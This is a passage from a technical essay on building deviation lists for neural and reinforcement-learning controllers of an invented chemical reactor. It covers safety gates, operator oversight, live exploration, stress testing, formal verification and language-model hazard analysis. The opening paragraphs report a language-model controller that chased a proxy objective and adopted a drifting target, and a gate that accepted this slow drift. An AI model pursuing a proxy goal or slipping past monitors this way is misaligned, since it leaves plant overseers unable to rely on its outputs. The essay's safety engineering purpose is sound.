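The errors the gate let through are more instructive for a deviation list than those it blocked. When a disturbance pushed the column away from its specification, the language model sometimes adopted the drifting purity as its new target. Without the gate, this happened in six of ten runs at one operating point. When the gate was in use, it accepted the early steps, and by the time it intervened, the last accepted target, which it used as a fallback, had drifted too. The gate limited the damage, but none of the runs that Rosenthal examined returned to specification within the hour.

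The drift came from a proxy objective. The prompt instructed the model to minimise accumulated error without making clear that this meant distance from the original specification. Adding one sentence to the prompt reduced the number of runs that drifted from six in ten to none. The evidence comes from one simulated column and, for this result, one language model. But a gate that checks only whether the next half-hour is safe will accept a slow departure from the intended target, regardless of the column or model.

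Rosenthal reports a detection rate of 100% for the gate but warns against treating it as a success. The gate's own simulation defined which proposals counted as unsafe, so this result was almost guaranteed. A reactor team should apply the same caution to a vendor's detection rate and ask who decided which outputs were wrong.

For the reactor, a back-off between the temperature target and the limit would also keep such a gate from blocking normal operation. The gate could catch a slow creep in the feed by comparing each accepted setpoint with the design intent value as well as the previous setpoint.

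### Will the operator notice?

Many HAZOP rows list the operator as a safeguard. Koelemij describes the human as the final barrier between the recommendation and the consequence when AI only gives advice. That barrier may be weak against a plausible error, because the output resembles what the operator would have chosen. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, which human-factors researchers call automation bias.

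Accident data suggest that adding a person to the loop brings its own failures. Pumfrey cites MacKenzie's 1994 survey of computer-related accidents up to the end of 1992, which attributed about 92% of the deaths to failures in the interaction between people and computers, 4% to physical faults in the computer and 3% to software. MacKenzie warned that the data were too poor for firm statistical conclusions, and the survey did not measure how often people catch a computer's mistakes. Pumfrey ranks alerts and warnings as a last resort, below removing the hazard, making it less likely or limiting its effects.

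Neither Koelemij's article nor Rosenthal's study measured how often operators notice a plausible error. ENEOS operators reviewed their controller's recommendations for six months, but this does not provide a detection rate either, because a count of accepted recommendations would not show how many of them were wrong.

An explanation may help when the error lies in the controller's reasoning. The language model in Rosenthal's study wrote a rationale for each proposal, and in some of the drifting runs it wrote explicitly that it was following the plant. An engineer who knew the specification could have spotted the mistake from that rationale. But the study had no human operators, and an operator who was unsure of the specification might have found the same text reassuring.

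Explanations of a network's output are much less useful when its inputs are false. If a reactor is at 90 °C but its thermometer reads five degrees low, the explanation would be that the network reduced the coolant because the reactor was at 85 °C, and nothing in it would make an operator doubt it. It would be more useful to display the heat balance, the age of each reading and the setpoint that a simple controller would have chosen, because the operator could compare these with the network's output.

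A team that wants to count the operator as a safeguard can insert errors such as the stale coolant temperature into a training simulator without warning, and record how many the operators catch and how long they take. Slow drift will probably be the hardest to catch. In the earlier example, the coolant flow falls by six points in 50 days, or about 0.04 points per eight-hour shift, while the temperature on the screen stays at 85 °C.

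## What deviations does learning on the live plant add?

So far the invented reactor's network has had fixed weights, so the controller the team reviewed in January is the one running the plant in August. If the network keeps learning after installation, the team also has to review exploration and updating. Exploration means taking an action to find out its effect rather than because the controller rates it best. For example, the network might raise the feed by 2% for half an hour to measure how far the temperature climbs. Updating means changing the weights, so that the same readings produce different setpoints afterwards.

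Exploratory moves and policy updates can happen independently. A plant can run exploratory moves for a week and leave the policy unchanged until engineers have studied the results. It can also update the policy every night from ordinary operating records, without any exploratory moves. A bad exploratory move usually ends within minutes or hours, but a bad update stays in the controller until somebody notices it.

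Bloor and colleagues distinguish safety during training from safety after deployment. They say process plants typically must stay within their limits at every step in both phases, whereas standard constrained training methods mostly address the finished policy's average violations.

### How a controller explores

The simplest method adds a random number to each output:

$$u = \pi(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

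Another method draws a setpoint from a stochastic policy each minute. The randomness can differ from state to state, so the team has to check it in several states. A designer can also have the controller deliberately choose informative moves. Bloor and colleagues describe agents that optimise a batch process while actively identifying its parameters.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented live trial, which combined random and deliberate choice. The controller ran the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply cold water to large buildings. Every five minutes, ten neural networks predicted the energy use of up to 100,000 possible actions. In 95% of steps the controller took the action with the best prediction, after marking down predictions on which the networks disagreed. In the other 5%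 it chose at random, favouring actions that had good predictions and on which the networks disagreed. It took about 14 of these exploratory actions in a full day of control.

They had a good reason to explore, because the existing records came from a rule-based controller that had kept many settings the same throughout. A network trained on those records often ignored the actions and predicted from the plant's state alone, so its predictions could be accurate but couldn't be used to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

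### How often does small noise add up?

Suppose the reactor's network adds independent normal noise, with a standard deviation of 1%, to both setpoints once a minute. Each change is usually small, but the network adds noise 1,440 times a day.

| Event | Chance in any minute | Times per day |
|---|---|---|
| Feed more than 3% away from the policy's choice | 0.27% | 3.9 |
| Feed more than 2% high | 2.3% | 33 |
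| Feed more than 2% high and coolant more than 2% low | 0.052% | 0.75 |

The joint move in the last row, which heats the reactor from both sides, occurs about every 32 hours. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2%, the move would occur 36 times a day.

These moves do little damage if they last only a minute. With 2% more feed and 2% less coolant, the reactor would eventually settle 2.2 °C higher. If the reactor takes ten minutes to cover 63% of the way to a new temperature, one minute adds only about 0.2 °C, and the next minute's noise is as likely to cancel the rise as to extend it. Over time, the noise gives the temperature an extra standard deviation of about 0.17 °C.

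For the same reason, the controller learns slowly from such noise. A one-minute change of 2% in the feed moves the temperature by about 0.1 °C, which is hard to detect against everyday variation of 1.5 °C. A designer may therefore want to hold each random move for longer. If each lasts half an hour, the joint move happens only about once every 40 days, but it adds around 2 °C when it does.

The back-off has to cover the extra variation from exploratory moves. In the earlier example, a reactor averaging 87 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C spent 33 minutes a day above its 90 °C alarm. Exploratory moves that last one minute each raise that to about 34 minutes, while moves of the same size that last half an hour raise it to about 48. The team therefore needs to know how long each move lasts as well as how large it is.

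### The step test as a precedent

Engineers already experiment on live plants. Before installing model predictive control, they usually run step tests to build its process model. An engineer moves one manipulated variable by a few per cent, holds it until the plant settles, and records the response. The engineer agrees the size and timing of each step with the shift team, and somebody watches the limits and can stop the test. The engineers stop testing once the model is good enough.

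Exploration serves the same purpose, but often without those arrangements. The algorithm chooses when to explore, several variables may move together, and the operators may see only a setpoint that makes no sense. Even a controller that isn't experimenting can unsettle them. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35-day run at ENEOS Materials, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Engineers had trained and reviewed that policy beforehand. If some of the moves had been experiments, the operators would have needed a way to tell them from mistakes, such as a "test in progress" message on the screen, which would take very little effort to add.

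A learning controller can also explore briefly and then stop. *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) reports that a controller could safely regulate temperature and airflow on a Google server floor after a few hours of exploration, which it used to fit a simple linear model. University of Waterloo course slides, also titled *Data center cooling using model predictive control*, add that it was more cost-effective than controllers based on data collected without exploration. This is good evidence for making deliberate test moves and keeping them brief. A runaway reaction is much less linear than a server floor, so the reactor would probably need tests at several operating points.

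### Where have controllers learned on live plants?

The Yokogawa controllers in chemical and gas plants explored in simulators. In the year after the 35-day run, the ENEOS controller handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and daily changes in feedstock, and it used about 40% less steam than manual operation, according to Control Global. The policy changed during this period through a planned update. Yokogawa prepared a new version from operating data, and the plant put it into service in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown.

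At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned agents now control the unit that removes acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) trained them in a simulator, checked them and introduced them in three phases, and kept the plant's existing safety functions in place. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15% less amine (the washing chemical) and steam, and about 5% less power, although the detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025. These figures come from the supplier, but they suggest that a plant can get much of the benefit without live exploration.

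Such controllers may soon become more common. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announces a version of the company's main control system with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. A team reviewing such a system should ask whether its policy can change after installation and who can change it.

In the chiller trials, Luo and colleagues let the controller explore on the live plant and retrained it there every day on the data collected so far. They tested it for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic, alternating it daily with the rule-based controller. It saved 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other.

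Exploration in these trials was tightly restricted. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions, and it discarded any action that it predicted would break one of 24 limits on the plant's measurements. The local control system could check and modify each command. An operator had to switch the AI on, and control went back to the old rules if the AI broke a limit by too much or found no permissible action. Luo and colleagues report that the AI kept to the measurement limits about as well as the old controller, which sometimes broke them too.

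The exothermic reactor is a harder case than the buildings in the trials. The trials could tolerate small violations of the measurement limits, since water that is slightly too warm for half an hour only makes a building less comfortable. The savings grew as the trials went on, but Luo and colleagues could not separate the effect of learning from the effects of software fixes and cooler weather.

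Google's data centres provide a longer record of change. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes a move from recommendations, which began in 2016, to direct control. Cooling Post reports that the AI system proposed actions every five minutes and that the local control system verified them. The AI system's energy savings rose from 12% to around 30% over nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge*, and Google expected further savings as training data accumulated. A controller reviewed in the first month would have behaved quite differently by the ninth.

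*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might be predictive control. That seems too cautious, since Luo and colleagues, who include Google staff, describe the system's algorithm as similar to their own. But the survey is right to call the chiller trials two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

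### Deviations from exploring and updating

The entries below come from working through the invented reactor, not from a published list.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| As well as | Network experiments with the feed during an upset | Stop exploration well below 88 °C |
| More | Exploration near a limit adds to everyday variation | Larger back-off while exploring |
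| As well as | Network explores while an operator tests the coolant valve | Switch that suspends exploration and marks the data |
| More | A test move never ends | Timer outside the network |
| Other than | An update learns from faulty data | Hold new data until someone has checked the instruments |
| Part of | The learner records the setpoint it asked for, not the flow it got | Log the measured flow |
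| Less | An update weakens the response to a rare regime | Permanent set of records and tests for that regime |
| Other than | The policy has drifted from the reviewed version | Limit on the difference from that version |

**During an upset**, noise can break a rule that the policy alone would satisfy. The team required that the feed not rise while the reactor is above 88 °C and getting hotter. If the policy holds the feed constant and adds fresh noise each minute, the feed rises half the time. Even if the policy cuts the feed by one point a minute, noise with a standard deviation of one point still raises it in about a quarter of the minutes.

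**An operator's test** can corrupt what the network learns. Suppose an operator tests the coolant valve by increasing the flow by 5%, just as the network tries 2% more feed. The coolant lowers the temperature by 2.5 °C and the feed raises it by 1.2 °C, so the reactor cools by 1.3 °C. If the learner does not know about the extra coolant, more feed will appear to cool the reactor. One such episode among thousands might not matter, but the same misleading data would recur if the plant always tested its valves on quiet mornings.

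**A test that never ends** could result from an ordinary software fault. If the network raises the feed by 3% and the program that should end the test then crashes, the flow controller keeps following the last setpoint. The reactor stays about 1.8 °C warmer than intended, which may not set off any alarm. The timer that ends the test should be in the flow controller, because a timer in the program would fail when the program crashed.

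**Faulty data** are worse for a network that updates than for a fixed one, because the damage can outlast the fault. If the thermometer sticks at 85 °C for a day, extra feed never appears to warm the reactor in that day's data. A learner rewarded for throughput would then tend to raise the feed. The weights learned from that data remain after the thermometer is repaired.

Luo and colleagues describe a milder case from the chiller trials, in which a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor used to check a 45 °F limit. Their controller learned to request 47 °F, which gave exactly 45 °F at the second sensor. This correction was useful while the error lasted, but if a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, a request for 47 °F would have broken the limit by 2 °F until the controller relearned. Calibration did shift readings abruptly in the trial data, so technicians should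 tell whoever runs the learning software before they adjust an instrument.

**Forgetting** happens when new training overwrites what a network learned from older data. Suppose the reactor's network retrains on the latest 90 days of data. By early December, those data contain nothing from August, and by the following June the network may have lost the correct response to warm coolant. Tests on recent data would not reveal this.

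A team can also remove a regime from the training data on purpose. Luo and colleagues found that their networks learned the effect of some pumps only when the team left out the old controller's data, although there was about ten times as much of it as of the other data. Leaving it out probably improved control, but would also have removed any weather or load that occurred only while the old controller was running.

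**Policy drift** can pass unnoticed if each version differs only slightly from the one before. The team can compare each new policy with the reviewed one over a fixed set of states $S$:

$$D = \max_{x \in S} \left| \pi_{\text{new}}(x) - \pi_{\text{reviewed}}(x) \right|.$$

If the largest change in feed exceeds, say, three points, the team reviews the new version before using it. The set of test states should include the rows of the earlier regime table, since a year of ordinary states would include hardly any with warm coolant at half load. The team should use the threshold only to decide when to review, because a large change may be an improvement and a small one in the wrong state may be dangerous.

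Luo and colleagues also worked with cooling experts to list a few dozen relationships that a sound model should reproduce, such as how energy use changes with the number of chillers running. The model's average error on these became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy it. A reactor team could do the same but should make every safety-related test a separate pass or fail, because a low average error can hide one response that goes in the wrong direction.

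### What the options cost

Freezing the policy removes exploration and updating, and it keeps the original review valid for as long as the plant stays the same. But equipment changes. Luo and colleagues note that chillers lose performance over months to years as deposits build up, then recover at once when cleaned. A frozen policy can't adapt to either change, so it needs monitoring and a date for its next review.

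Exploring only in a simulator lets the controller make its worst mistakes where they do no harm, but it requires an accurate simulator. Luo and colleagues explored on the live plant largely because they did not have one.

A plant can instead restrict exploration to an approved region. For the reactor, the team might allow it only below 86 °C, between 70 and 90% load, with the coolant valve less than 80% open and no active alarms. The team could also cap the noise at 2%, which would alter only about one draw in 20. By simple addition, the worst joint move, held until the reactor settled, would take it from 86 °C to 88.2 °C. The earlier rough model, in which the reaction speeds up as it warms, gives about 88.5 °C. These limits would make learning slow and patchy. A reactor averaging 87 °C would be cool enough to explore only about a quarter of the time, and the controller would learn nothing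 about warm coolant at half load, where its data are weakest.

Limiting the network's share of the output has a similar effect. Bras, Louw and Bradshaw (2024), in *Safe, visualizable reinforcement learning for process control with a warm-started actor network*, first train the network to imitate an existing proportional-integral (PI) controller, then blend the two:

$$u = h\,u_{\text{RL}} + (1-h)\,u_{\text{PI}}.$$

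If $h$ is 0.2, an exploratory error of 5% in the network's output reaches the plant as 1%. Improvements in the network's output are reduced by the same factor. Brandner and Lucia restricted learning in another way, by letting the network change only a recipe's settings.

The remaining option is to collect data from the plant, retrain offline and review the new version before installing it, as ENEOS did. The plant can keep the old version ready, and ENEOS staff said they would return to it immediately if the new one failed. This process takes staff time and delays every improvement. Old records also may not show how well the new policy would perform. Bloor and colleagues explain that the standard estimate reweights past results by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. Most industrial controllers are deterministic. If the old one always sent 80% feed in some state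 and the new one would send 82%, the weight is zero and the estimate can't use that record.

For the reactor, the best choice is probably to retrain offline and review each new version, adding announced test moves inside the approved region when the records contain too little information. Daily retraining would produce up to 365 versions a year, and no HAZOP team could review them all. If the owners still want daily retraining, the team has to review the update process instead, including who checks the data, which tests can block a new version and how quickly the plant can return to the old one.

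## Can simulation, formal verification or language models find deviations a team has missed?

A small team listing deviations in a meeting will overlook some, even if the network is never retrained. Engineers can look for more by running the network in a simulator until it fails, trying to prove that its outputs stay within bounds, or asking a language model to draft extra entries for the list.

### Random tests and the rule of three

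For the invented reactor, a random test might draw a load, a coolant temperature and a set of sensor errors, run the network through a simulated day, and check whether the temperature passed 90 °C. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) proposes this kind of check for neural controllers. Engineers choose an acceptable probability of violation and a confidence level, then use sampled runs to check whether the controller meets them.

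A controller that passes every run may still fail sometimes. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, and after 3,000 runs it could be 0.1%. If each run covers one day, that is one failure every 100 days or every 1,000 days (just under three years). To show that the reactor fails less than once in 30 years, the team would need about 33,000 clean runs. At a minute of computing per run, that takes 23 days on one processor, which is feasible.

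The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that each condition comes up as often in the tests as it will in the plant. Three thousand runs with coolant between 10 and 25 °C don't show how the network behaves at 30 °C. Random testing is also inefficient at finding rare failures. If the network fails in 0.1% of conditions, 300 random runs will miss the problem 74% of the time.

### Grids and adaptive search

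A grid of tests covers the conditions more evenly, but the number of runs grows quickly. Testing every combination of five disturbances at ten levels each takes 100,000 runs. A coarser grid leaves gaps, like the missing wind speeds in the RL-STPA drone tests.

Some teams have nevertheless simulated very large sets of deviations. Alhadiyah, an engineer at Petrochemical Industries Co. in Kuwait, describes a study of a polystyrene plant that covered 37,170 deviations, including single, double and triple failures of different sizes. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the severity of new deviations without simulating them. Ziani, Hassall and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence in process safety and risk management* that 45% of single failures were highly severe, compared with 73% of double failures and 93% of triple failures.

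Those percentages overstate the case for examining combinations. If a combination were severe only when at least one of its failures would be severe alone, about 70% of random pairs and 84% of random triples would still be severe. Interactions between failures therefore seem to add only two or three percentage points for pairs and about nine for triples. A team that has already dealt with the single failures will gain less from examining pairs than the raw figures suggest.

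Adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes one form, adaptive stress testing, in which a second learning program acts as an adversary and chooses disturbances at each step. Its reward favours failures that are likely to occur. Researchers had earlier used the technique to find the most likely routes to a mid-air collision with a prototype collision-avoidance system. In the reactor, the adversary might choose small changes in coolant temperature and sensor error every minute. Its reward would be higher if the reactor overheated under the conditions of an ordinary warm afternoon than if it overheated because of three simultaneous sensor faults.

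If simulator runs are slow, a faster model can screen the candidates first. *DreamTest* (2026) trains such a model to predict the agent's next action and whether a test will end in failure, so that the simulator runs only the most promising tests. Its trials covered parking, a simulated humanoid and a self-driving car.

The rule of three does not apply to an adaptive search, because the program is designed to pick unusual conditions. Three thousand runs without a failure in such a search are encouraging, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

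### DEPLOY-RL

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) combines an adaptive search with a statistical rule for deciding whether to put a trained controller into service. The engineer first chooses which disturbances to vary (the stress parameters) and how often each condition should occur (the stress distribution). On a papermaking simulator, the parameters were sensor noise, delay and drift. On the Tennessee Eastman plant, they were its 21 built-in disturbances, plus noise and sticking valves. The distribution was 70% normal running and 30% stress.

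Each simulated condition $x$ receives a score,

$$f(x) = 1 - (0.5\,v + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,r),$$

where $v$ is the rate of limit violations, $c$ measures the worst 5% of outcomes, and $r$ is the recovery time as a fraction of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

The search looks for the boundary between conditions that pass and conditions that fail. After 50 initial runs, a statistical model predicts the score at untested conditions. The next run goes to the condition with the highest value of

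$$a(x) = -|\mu(x) - 0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted score and $\sigma$ its uncertainty. The weight $w$ is larger for conditions that are common in the stress distribution. The formula therefore favours conditions that are close to the boundary, poorly understood and likely to occur.

A separate network then uses the search results to estimate the policy's risk, $\hat p$. Jang and colleagues calibrated these estimates on 500 other policies whose results they knew, and chose a margin $q$ large enough to cover the underestimate for about 90% of them. The decision rule has three outcomes:

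- Deploy the policy if $\hat p + q \le 0.05$.
- Reject it if $\hat p > 0.05$.
- Otherwise abstain, and leave a conventional controller in charge.

For example, with a margin of 0.02, the rule would deploy a policy with an estimated risk of 0.02, abstain at 0.04 and reject at 0.06.

The table gives average results for the two simulators. Coverage is the share of policies that received a definite answer, either deploy or reject.

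| Method | Unsafe share of deployed policies | Coverage | Unsafe share at 85% coverage | Runs per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% | 152 |
| Ensemble of networks | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% | 320 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 9.2% | 81.4% | 8.8% | 280 |
| Boundary search without the weight $w$ | – | – | 7.2% | 185 |

DEPLOY-RL roughly halved both the unsafe share and the number of runs compared with the ensemble, the best other method in the main comparison. It needed only 18% fewer runs than the plain boundary search, so most of the saving in runs seems to come from searching near the boundary, while the weighting mainly improves the decisions.

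The guarantee is much weaker than the measured rate of 4.4%. It allows up to a 10% chance that a policy is both unsafe and deployed. If the method deployed half the policies it assessed, a fifth of the deployed policies could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. A policy counts as unsafe only if it fails in more than 5% of the stress conditions, so one that fails in 4% of them counts as safe.

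The score may suit papermaking, where a violation means paper that is slightly too wet or too heavy, but it would be a poor choice for the reactor. If $v$, $c$ and $r$ are all 0.2, the score is exactly 0.8 and the run passes. The reactor team should count any run that reaches the 95 °C trip as a failure, whatever happens in the rest of it.

The guarantee also holds only for the stated stress distribution. When the real conditions differed from it by 10%, the unsafe share rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%, or 9.2% with regular recalibration. The Tennessee Eastman simulator comes with a list of 21 disturbances, but somebody has to write the list for a real plant, and if it omits coolant at 30 °C, the guarantee won't cover a heatwave.

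A plant would also struggle to find 500 comparable policies for calibration, because a supplier normally delivers one controller. Jang and colleagues produced their policies by repeating the training with different settings and random seeds. The boundary search is still useful without the guarantee. If it shows that the reactor's network fails when the temperature reading is three minutes late and the coolant is above 22 °C, the team can add that combination to its list.

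### Proving a bound on the network's output

A simulator run tests one set of conditions, whereas a formal proof covers every point in a region. In the simplest form of formal verification, called open-loop verification, a program checks the network without the plant. The engineer specifies a range for each input (the precondition) and a requirement on the output (the postcondition).

Suppose a very small network sets the reactor's feed from its temperature $T$ with

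$$F = 80 + h_1 - h_2,\qquad h_1 = \max(0,\,T-85),\qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,2(T-85)).$$

The team wants proof that the feed never exceeds 82% between 85 and 89 °C. Over that range $h_1$ lies between 0 and 4, and $h_2$ between 0 and 8. If the program treats the two as independent, it calculates a maximum feed of 80 + 4 − 0 = 84%, too high to prove the requirement. The true maximum is 80%, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ always rise together.

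The program can get a tighter bound by splitting the range. From 85 to 87 °C the upper bound on the feed is 80 + 2 − 0 = 82%, and from 87 to 89 °C it is 80 + 4 − 4 = 80%. Both halves meet the requirement, so the proof is complete. Real verifiers use better bounds, but many also split a problem until they have proved every part or found an input that breaks the requirement.

An annual competition compares these programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which a tool earned ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The 25 benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with around 138 million weights. A process controller with a few dozen inputs is much smaller, so network size is unlikely to be the main obstacle to checking it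 in isolation.

An open-loop proof covers the network's response but not what the plant does next. It can show that the feed never exceeds 82%, but whether the reactor stays below 90 °C also depends on the coolant, the reaction and every later setpoint.

### Adding the plant

In closed-loop verification, the program starts with a set of plant states $X_0$ and calculates every state the plant could reach after each step:

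$$X_{t+1} \supseteq \{\,g(x, \pi(x)) : x \in X_t\,\},$$

where $g$ is the plant model and $\pi$ the network. For the reactor, $X_0$ might contain all temperatures from 84 to 86 °C, and the requirement might be that no reachable state in the next hour is above 90 °C.

The exact set soon becomes too complicated, so the program encloses it in a simpler shape, such as a box. The box includes some states that the plant cannot reach, and this excess can grow at every step. If the box extends past 90 °C, the program has neither proved the requirement nor found a real failure.

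*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four closed-loop tools on 12 benchmarks, none of them a chemical plant. The table gives some results for CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich.

| Plant | State variables | Units in hidden layers | Simulated time | CORA's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | Proved in 3 s |
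| Simple car | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | Proved in 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
| Aircraft | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 | 2 s | Found a violation in 7 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No answer after 95 s |

CORA proved 14 of the 23 requirements it attempted, found violations of seven and could not decide two. One of the 14 proofs used a smaller set of starting states than the benchmark specified. In the docking case, the simulations looked stable but the calculated set of reachable states grew out of control. Training also affects how easy a network is to verify. On a robot navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds for a normally trained controller and two seconds for one trained to tolerate uncertain inputs.

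*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a tool that tracks how later states depend on earlier ones. It handled 10 of 12 benchmark problems in a version where time advances in steps, and proved six of the eight requirements that were true. It was less successful with an emergency-braking network that processes images, settling 1,116 of the 3,868 regions, out of 10,000, that an earlier method had left undecided.

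The two sets of results also show how much a proof depends on the plant model. CORA proved that a pendulum modelled in continuous time stays within its angle limit. The same requirement failed when Akinwande and colleagues approximated the motion in steps of 0.05 seconds. A reactor team should therefore check how the verifier's model treats time, as well as whether its heat balance is right.

A designer can also arrange for the proof before training the network. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, train a network to copy a predictive controller that can tolerate errors up to $\varepsilon$ in its own output. If the network stays within that error, it inherits the controller's safety guarantee. The main condition is that every state $x$ has a training state $x^*$ close enough to satisfy

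$$\lVert x - x^* \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon_D}{L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}}},$$

where $\varepsilon_D$ is the largest error on the training data, and the two $L$ values limit how fast each controller's output can change. Alsmeier and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated stirred-tank reactor with four state variables, which is much closer to the invented plant than a quadrotor is.

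The condition lets an engineer calculate the data coverage needed, but it requires a lot of data. Suppose the allowed error is 2 points of coolant flow, the training error is 0.5, and the two $L$ values are 3 and 4.5 points per unit of distance. Every state then needs a training state within 0.2 units. If distance means the largest difference in any one variable, the points of a grid can be 0.4 units apart. Four variables that each span ten units need $25^4$, or about 390,000, points, and six variables need about 244 million. Data from a plant historian would never cover the states this evenly, so the data have to come from running the predictive controller on a model.

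Coverage is enough only if the nearby training state also lies in a region where the predictive controller's output varies smoothly. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the spacing therefore has to come from tuning or judgement.

None of these tools supplies the requirements that the controller must meet. A proof that the reactor stays below 90 °C will not reveal that unreacted material is building up at 80 °C unless somebody has also written a limit for that buildup. When a proof fails, a counterexample can still add to the deviation list because it gives the exact state in which the network breaks the rule.

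### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can suggest hazards the team hasn't mentioned, and it doesn't need a simulator or a formal requirement to do so. Its usefulness depends on how many of the experts' hazards it recovers, how many false ones it adds, and how many valid ones it finds that the experts missed.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, come closest to measuring whether language models can find deviations a team has missed. They gave four models the same piping diagram and compared the resulting HAZOP worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The similarity scores may have been high because HAZOP worksheets share a lot of standard wording.

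At those rates, a team would read about three to five scenarios for each valid one. The most productive model, Gemini, wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, of which perhaps 7 to 13 would be valid. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, so nearly all the expense is the team's reading time. Neither the similarity score nor the validity rate shows how many of the experts' hazards the models recovered, or whether any valid scenarios were new to the experts. The models also relied too heavily on procedures as safeguards.

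Studies of other methods reached similar conclusions. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for STPA on emergency braking and electricity demand management. They found that it might be inadequate without human intervention but, with careful design, might outperform experts. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when each carried out STPA alone. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried a model on a portable water production system and had system experts review the output. They present the model as support for the early stages of a study.

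Language models may also consider deviations one at a time, as HAZOP does. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models 60 scenarios with sensor readings. The models almost always recognised a single reading above its limit. None gave a precautionary warning when several readings were high at the same time but each was below its limit. A model with that weakness would probably have failed to flag the reactor at 95% load with coolant at 23.5 °C.

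Most of these studies used models such as GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best available, so their error rates are probably out of date. The choice of model matters. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a language-model tool carry out STPA on itself and checked how many of 21 principles for such tools appeared in the result. A strong pair of models produced 18 and a weaker pair 12. The prompt already contained the principles, so this tested applying known ideas more than discovering new ones.

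That tool also divides the work sensibly. Ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and STPA type, and the language model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. The reactor network's two setpoints give eight slots, and the model cannot skip any of them. With models from five suppliers, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, although a count does not show how many were correct. But the language model also drafts the list of controllers and actions, so if it leaves out the operator's command to switch the network on, the software creates no slot for the handover at 89 °C.

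A team can test a current language model by having it draft a table for a plant that experts have already reviewed. People should match the model's entries to the experts', because automatic word matching could make a good model look poor. Tetteh and colleagues found that match rates were 43 to 61 percentage points lower when analyses were compared by shared words instead of by meaning.

### What each method takes as given

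| Method | What people have to supply | What they get back |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests | Simulator, definition of failure, frequency of each condition | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| Adaptive search | Simulator, definition of failure, disturbances to vary | Particular failures |
| Formal verification | Plant model, starting states, requirement | A proof, a violation or no answer |
| Language model | Description of the plant and its controllers | Possible deviations, some of them wrong |

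The fouled jacket shows why a team might use these methods together. If the simulator always has a clean jacket, more runs won't reveal the problem, and a proof based on the same model will no longer apply to the real reactor by the end of the summer. A language model may well suggest fouling, because it is common in heat exchangers, but the suggestion doesn't show whether this network could still control the reactor. To test that, an engineer can add fouling to the simulator as a stress parameter and search for the amount at which the reactor first passes 90 °C.

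## Can a list of deviations for a learned controller be complete?

Simulation, proof and language models can all lengthen a deviation list, but a longer list may still have gaps. In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) reduces the problem to whether you have thought of everything and, if so, how you know, and says that common methods such as HAZOP cannot answer these questions. Whether a list for the invented reactor can be complete depends on what it is supposed to cover: every kind of error, every plant state in which an error matters, or every route from an error to harm.

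### Categories, contexts and scenarios

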